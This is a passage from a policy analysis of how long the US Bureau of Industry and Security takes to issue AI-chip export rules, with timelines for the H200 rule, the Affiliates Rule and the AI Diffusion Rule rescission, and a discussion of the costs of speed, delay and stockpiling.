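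This doesn't fully explain the wait for the rescission, because nobody in the administration seems to have wanted to keep the quotas. BIS could have deleted them in 2025 and argued about a replacement afterwards. It didn't, partly because officials wanted to keep parts of the old rule and had to decide which, and partly because they had little reason to hurry. Exporters had already got most of what they wanted from the press release, and the remaining burden fell mostly on compliance lawyers. I suspect the lack of urgency mattered more, since BIS can decide which paragraphs to keep within weeks when senior officials ask it to.

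Caution over relations with China could also explain delay, but only in a rule aimed at China. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, BIS suspended a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies' subsidiaries. An administration willing to do that might well delay a new control on Chinese AI companies' access to chips, or the listing of a company that serves them. But rescinding quotas for Malaysia and Poland would not have offended Beijing, and the February 2026 draft mostly set the terms on which other countries could buy chips.

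Finally, Bessent's charge about the pen might apply to the rule as well as to Megaspeed. If Commerce's leaders opposed tighter controls, they could have delayed a replacement just by not drafting one, and it would make sense for Treasury and the National Security Council to end up writing it. Lutnick's reported resistance fits this explanation. But the remote access rule shows that when the White House wanted a text, other officials could write it and have BIS publish it. They could presumably have done the same in 2025, so Commerce's control of the drafting can have delayed the rule only as long as the President, or the people acting for him, allowed it.

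## How long different rules took, and what the quick ones left out

Eighteen months is a long time even for BIS. The table lists eleven BIS actions on AI chips, models and computing in order of publication. Two certainly took more than a year, and a third may have.

| Action | First known work or announcement | Published | Elapsed time | Kind of rule | Firm start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Spring 2022, as officials remembered it | October 13, 2022 | About 6 months | Interim final | No |
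| October 2023 chip rule | October 13, 2022, when comments on the previous rule opened | October 25, 2023 | 377 days at most | Interim final | No |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | January 19, 2021, presidential order | January 29, 2024 | 3 years and 10 days | Proposed, never finished | Yes |
| Corrections to the October 2023 rules | Between October 25 and November 27, 2023 | April 4, 2024 | 129 to 162 days | Interim final | No |
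| Reports from AI developers | October 30, 2023, presidential order | September 11, 2024 | 317 days | Proposed, never finished | Yes |
| Memory chip rule | Late July 2024, press report | December 5, 2024 | At least 4 months | Interim final | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | December 19, 2024, company blog post | January 15, 2025 | At least 27 days | Interim final | No |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | November 1, 2025, White House fact sheet | November 12, 2025 | 11 days | Final | Yes |
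| H200 rule | December 8, 2025, President's announcement | January 15, 2026 | 38 days | Final | Yes |
| Rescission of most of the AI Diffusion Rule | May 7, 2025, when a notice reached OIRA | November 19, 2026 | At least 561 days | Interim final | No |
| Remote access controls | July or early August 2026, estimated from a press report | November 19, 2026 | About 4 months | Interim final | No |

A start date counts as firm here if a public document shows when the President or the White House ordered or announced the action, though work may have begun privately before then. Most of the other start dates are only the earliest public signs of a rule. The 27 days for the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, run from a blog post in which an Oracle executive was already attacking the framework by name (Glueck 2024, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*), so BIS must have been writing it well before that.

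OIRA received a rescission notice from BIS six days before the press release of May 13, 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). So BIS had a draft before the May 15 compliance deadline, but still took 18 months to publish a rescission. The second round of clearance that Mooney described in June was presumably for a revised version of this draft.

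BIS is fast compared with other agencies. In 2009, GAO studied 16 rules from across the government and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The study is old and small, and most agencies lack BIS's exemptions from public-comment requirements and most lawsuits. BIS did have to take comments on its cloud proposal, and publishing the draft alone took three years.

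### Where the time went

Public dates allow a rough division of the time for three of the rules, in days:

| Stage | October 2023 chip rule | April 2024 corrections | January 2026 H200 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments on the previous rule | 110 | Overlapped with later stages | None |
| Drafting, consultation, assessment and legal review | 252 | 33 | 35, including OIRA |
| OIRA review | 7 at most | 115 | Included above |
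| Release or clearance to publication | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 377 | 162 | 38 |

Of the 252 days for the October 2023 rule, at least 140 went on work inside BIS, which said on June 20 that it had not yet sent the draft to other agencies. That leaves at most 112 for the other departments. OIRA then took a week at most, but the draft still changed during its review. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Semiconductor* (2023) reports that OIRA approved the rule "consistent with change", the label it uses for such drafts.

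Judging by the docket number, BIS appears to have had a final text of the H200 rule on January 12, 2026, 35 days after the President's announcement. That left five weeks, including Christmas, for all the work before publication.

These dates show when a draft moved between offices, but not what anyone did with it in between. In a month of consultation, officials could have spent four weeks arguing about a threshold, or left the draft unread for most of that time and then reviewed it in an afternoon.

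### The H200 rule

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the rule essentially codified what the administration had already said on social media. The President's announcement probably saved more time than anything else. Departments would normally have argued over whether to sell the chips at all, but he had already publicly decided that, so they only had to settle the conditions.

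BIS also had much less to write than in 2022. It needed only one new measure, for memory bandwidth, which it defined in the same paragraph as the new conditions for applicants. ECRA's exemption let BIS skip public comments and the usual 30-day wait. OIRA still had a role because the rule was significant, but it must have either finished its review quickly or waived it.

The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated possible Chinese purchases, which BIS had not done. It calculated that Chinese buyers could acquire Nvidia and AMD chips with as much computing power as nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration allowed every newly eligible chip. These are upper limits that depend on how many licenses BIS approves, but even a rough range like this would have given other departments and Congress figures to debate.

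BIS also didn't explain some odd features of the rule. The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Under the Federal Register text, the presumption of denial still applies to shipments from other countries and to Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect it more easily.

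TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they also have to enter the United States before they can go to China. One reason is that the independent laboratory must test them on US soil. Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of its H200 revenue from China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. This payment may be another reason, since a shipment that passes through the United States is presumably easier to charge for, but the preamble doesn't mention it.

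The rule did not end the disagreement between departments. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing BIS staff to approve H200 licenses faster. Two of its sources said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. This isn't necessarily improper if the departments had their chance to appeal, but the reports don't say whether they did.

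Few sales followed. Stanciuc writes that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back its own approvals. On an earnings call that month, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. BIS had changed its policy in 38 days, but the trade that the change was meant to allow had stopped by 11 months after the announcement.

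### Letters instead of rules

BIS can act even faster by notifying a company directly. Several sections of the EAR let it "inform" an exporter that certain shipments need a license because they might go to a prohibited use or user. It can do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. An "is informed" letter needs no preamble, public comments or publication in the Federal Register, and it doesn't go through OIRA's review of rules.

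On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered future chips roughly as powerful as the A100. AMD received a similar notice. The public learned of the requirement five days later, when Nvidia told its investors.

BIS released the October 2022 rule six weeks after the letter. Because Nvidia already needed a license for its best chips, the two-week gap before the rule's chip controls took effect mattered much less.

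The April 2025 letter dealt with Nvidia's H20, a chip that complied with the existing rules. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules, and at one point told investors it expected to sell more than a million of them there in 2024, for $12 billion. The H20 was poor value for training large models but not for running them, and CSIS cites an Epoch AI researcher who recommended banning its export for that reason. But BIS's December 2024 memory rule exempted memory permanently attached to a processor, so the H20 remained legal to export.

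On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. BIS would have had to add a new measure to ECCN 3A090 to get the same result with a rule, since the H20 was below the existing thresholds. In a letter, it could name the chip, along with others that matched its memory or connection speed. The government reversed course just as easily in July, when Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licenses.

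Letters work well for AI chips because a few companies design nearly all of the best ones. Their main weakness is that they bind only the companies that receive them, so a competitor can keep selling a similar chip until it gets its own letter. Other companies can't read the letters to learn how BIS is thinking, and nobody outside the government can check the agency's reasons.

BIS sometimes replaces a letter with a rule for everyone. CSIS mentions an early November 2024 order, apparently made through such a letter, telling TSMC to stop sending chips used for AI to China. About ten weeks later, BIS published a general due diligence rule for chip factories (BIS (2025)). The letter dealt with the urgent case, which gave BIS time to write definitions and exceptions that would suit other manufacturers.

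### The Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List could often get around its listing by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. Before September 2025, an order from an unlisted subsidiary was only a warning sign for the exporter, who had to check that the goods wouldn't end up with the parent. The Affiliates Rule extended the license requirements to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. It also covered companies on a separate list of military users and some of those under Treasury sanctions.

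The law firm Covington gives an example of how the shares add up. Company A is on the Entity List and owns 10% of Company C. Company B is on the military list and owns another 40%. Together they own 50%, which is enough for the rule to cover Company C. Company C is then subject to the strictest requirements that apply to either owner, so the restrictions on a 10% owner can determine which goods it may buy.

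It isn't clear how long BIS worked on this rule, so the table lists only its suspension. BIS issued the rule on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the same day, with comments due a month later. The drafters could borrow the 50% test from Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions. The rule left much more work to exporters, who immediately had to find out who owned their foreign customers, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

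BIS gave temporary relief for some sales, including many to allied countries, but Covington noticed that the rule contained two expiry dates for it, November 28 in the introduction and December 1 in the regulation itself. Covington advised that the later date appeared to be correct. A company that relied on the introduction would have lost only a few days of relief, but anyone with time to compare the two passages could easily have caught the error.

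The rule was in force for 42 days. The White House announced a suspension on November 1, after trade talks with China, and BIS put it into effect on November 10. Suspending the rule was easier than writing a control because BIS only had to pause its earlier amendments and set an end date. BIS paused them for every country, although the deal was with China. A suspension only for companies with Chinese owners would have taken more drafting, and other governments might have objected to it.

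The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until January 10, 2027. The Federal Register received the text on November 5 and published it on November 9, the last day of the original suspension. BIS classified the extension as not significant, so OIRA didn't have to review it. China suspended its own controls on 16 American companies for the same two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that suspension to the latest round of trade talks.

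As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended but could return in five weeks. When BIS extended the suspension, the comment period on the rule had been closed for a year, but BIS said it had not considered the public comments and would do so in future rulemakings. The extension's background section also misdates the original rule's publication as September 20 instead of September 30.

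### The costs of speed

On January 13, 2025, the day BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, six trade associations asked President Biden to stop publishing last-minute export rules. In their letter, which the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) posted, they accused the administration of an "unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms". BIS had not published a draft or asked for data, and according to the letter it had not consulted companies or academics. The associations also objected to a second rule they expected within days, which would change the December 2024 memory rule while BIS was still taking comments on the December rule.

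The associations said they had learned of the plan for the AI Diffusion Rule in December, and SIIA, another industry group, had already written to the White House about reports of the coming rule (*Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). Companies could therefore lobby against the general idea. But without an official draft, most couldn't tell BIS that a particular definition wouldn't work, which is probably the most useful thing companies can contribute.

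William Reinsch, who ran BIS's predecessor in the 1990s and later represented companies, is a fairly good judge of complaints about consultation. In CSIS's *Process Fouls and Consultations*, he writes that business "never believes consultation has been adequate", but he thought the complaint had some truth this time. The AI Diffusion Rule was around 160 pages in the version he read, and rules that complex always contain errors that companies find as soon as they try to comply. He would have preferred BIS to slow down and leave the rules to the next administration. He expected the new officials to keep most of BIS's rules because they shared the same concerns about China, but they disowned the AI Diffusion Rule four months later.

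The rules of that winter needed fixes. BIS released the memory rule on December 2, 2024, and amended and clarified it 45 days later in the due diligence rule of January 16, 2025. On February 14, BIS had to correct the due diligence rule because the license requirement in ECCN 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, was wrong (Federal Register, 2025).

In late 2023, Mary Thornton of the Semiconductor Industry Association had already complained that BIS published both the October 2022 and October 2023 rules under "irregular and compressed time frames". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at ‘All Time High,’ Chip Industry Official Says*, she asked BIS to at least issue any new controls as proposed rules. She said companies plan several years ahead, and that even rumors of a control can lead foreign customers to choose non-US suppliers.

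This last point weakens the case for her request. A proposed rule would reduce confusion about the final text, but customers who avoid American chips because of a rumor would have a stronger reason to avoid them after reading an official draft. Companies repeated the request to GAO in 2024. According to MeriTalk's summary of GAO's report, they also wanted faster answers to their questions and more contact with BIS before publication. BIS could do more of both without showing buyers what to stockpile. In April 2025 the association asked more broadly for a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the existing controls were working (Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025)).

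### The costs of delay

High-bandwidth memory shows most clearly what buyers can do while BIS is preparing a rule. AI chips need it to keep their processors supplied with data, and it accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. BIS left it out of the country-wide controls in both 2022 and 2023. CSIS gives this order of events for 2024:

- In February, the Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly began buying the equipment to make high-bandwidth memory, shortly after American commentators suggested controlling it.
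- In late July, Reuters reported that new US controls were likely to cover the memory.
- By early August, Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a massive scale.
- On December 2, BIS released the control.

Even then, the memory control didn't apply for about another month. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a podcast discussion recorded the day the rule was released, Jordan Schneider predicted that planes full of memory chips would fly to China over the holidays. One of his guests, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, thought the grace period was there because sellers held stocks of an older type of memory that Nvidia no longer wanted. An immediate ban would have left them with few buyers.

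Chinese factories also stocked up on chipmaking tools. Patel said China's share of sales at the major toolmakers rose from around 30% before the October 2022 rule to the high 40s, peaking at 49% at some companies. Gregory Allen of CSIS, the other guest, said Chinese customers had bought three to five years' worth of equipment and, according to ASML, were struggling to install it as fast as it arrived.

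These figures are shares of the toolmakers' sales, so they also rise when customers elsewhere buy less. China was expanding its production of older types of chips too, and Patel thought loopholes in the rules had encouraged the buying. But the uninstalled machines are good evidence of stockpiling, because a factory meeting only current demand would have little reason to buy tools it couldn't yet use.

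Schneider gave the December 2024 rules no better than a C+ and called their late release "deeply harmful". Allen thought they were stronger than the 2023 rules but that stockpiling had reduced their effect. He blamed the pace on negotiations with US departments, American industry and allied governments. He thought these talks produced more than 200 pages that everyone could accept, but only one update a year, while Chinese buyers looked for gaps continuously.

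The critics are right about July to December, but a faster process would not have prevented all of the stockpiling. CXMT began buying equipment in February because outsiders had worked out what BIS would logically control next, and BIS can't stop people from guessing. BIS could shorten the time between the first credible report of a control and the control itself. For the memory rule, this was about four months, or five including the grace period, and CSIS reports that the stockpiling began within days.

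Delay has different effects when BIS is loosening a control. Expecting a license requirement to disappear gives buyers no reason to stockpile chips, though it might lead them to postpone orders. Exporters also spend longer following a rule the government no longer wants, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Ways to shorten the process

More staff would help most with drafting and corrections. A second BIS team that understood the chip rules could have worked on the mistakes in the October 2022 rule while the first team redesigned the thresholds. GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025) recommended better workforce planning. GAO records that Commerce said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further to the recommendations. Extra drafters wouldn't help much with a rule like the February 2026 replacement, which Commerce withdrew after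 drafting it.

Congress could set deadlines. BIS came within a day of meeting its deadline to add AI provisions to its cloud proposal, but that deadline didn't cover the final rule, which BIS never finished. BIS also fell behind ECRA's schedule for supporting work on emerging technologies. If it missed a deadline for a chip rule, companies probably couldn't sue to enforce the deadline.

If a new restriction had a public deadline, Chinese buyers would also know roughly when to finish stockpiling. Deadlines seem more useful for corrections and for rules that loosen a control. Congress could require BIS to publish a rescission within, say, 90 days of announcing that it will no longer enforce a rule. That requirement would have forced BIS to decide by August 2025 which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule to keep.

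A threshold that updates automatically would avoid some rulemaking. Suppose BIS set the limit for chips at 30% of the total processing performance of the best chip on sale in the United States. If that chip's performance is 15,800, the limit is 4,740, close to the 4,800 that BIS chose in 2022. When a chip with twice the performance comes out, the limit rises to 9,480 without anyone amending the EAR.

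This formula would suit a government that wants to keep China a fixed distance behind, but the Biden administration wanted the gap to grow. BIS would also have to define the formula's terms, including whether two processors in one package count as one chip, and whether a chip is "on sale" when a company announces it or when customers receive it.

The larger problem is that BIS usually erred in what it measured or left out, rather than in where it set the threshold. The A800 and H800 escaped the 2022 controls because BIS had put too much weight on connection speed. High-bandwidth memory was missing from the country-wide controls until December 2024, and the H20 was legal because BIS didn't count the memory speed that made it useful for running models. A formula that moved the 4,800 threshold up or down would not have fixed any of these, because somebody had to notice each mistake and write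 a new control.

Simpler rules might save more time. Schneider argued that the US should use its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment to avoid long negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands, and should make fewer concessions to industry. A ban on selling a type of tool to all of China needs fewer definitions than one that depends on which factory will use the tool and for what. But it would stop sales of tools for making ordinary chips, which BIS has so far chosen to allow, and allies might retaliate or cooperate less on the next control. Much of the length of BIS's rules comes from trying to avoid these effects.

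BIS could also combine its existing powers better by sending letters to the few companies that sell a dangerous chip, then publishing a proposed rule and taking comments while the letters prevent stockpiling. Companies would get the drafts they have been asking for, and buyers would gain little from reading them. This would work best for a chip like the H20, which only Nvidia makes. It would be hard for chipmaking tools, which have many more suppliers, including foreign ones that BIS can't always reach.
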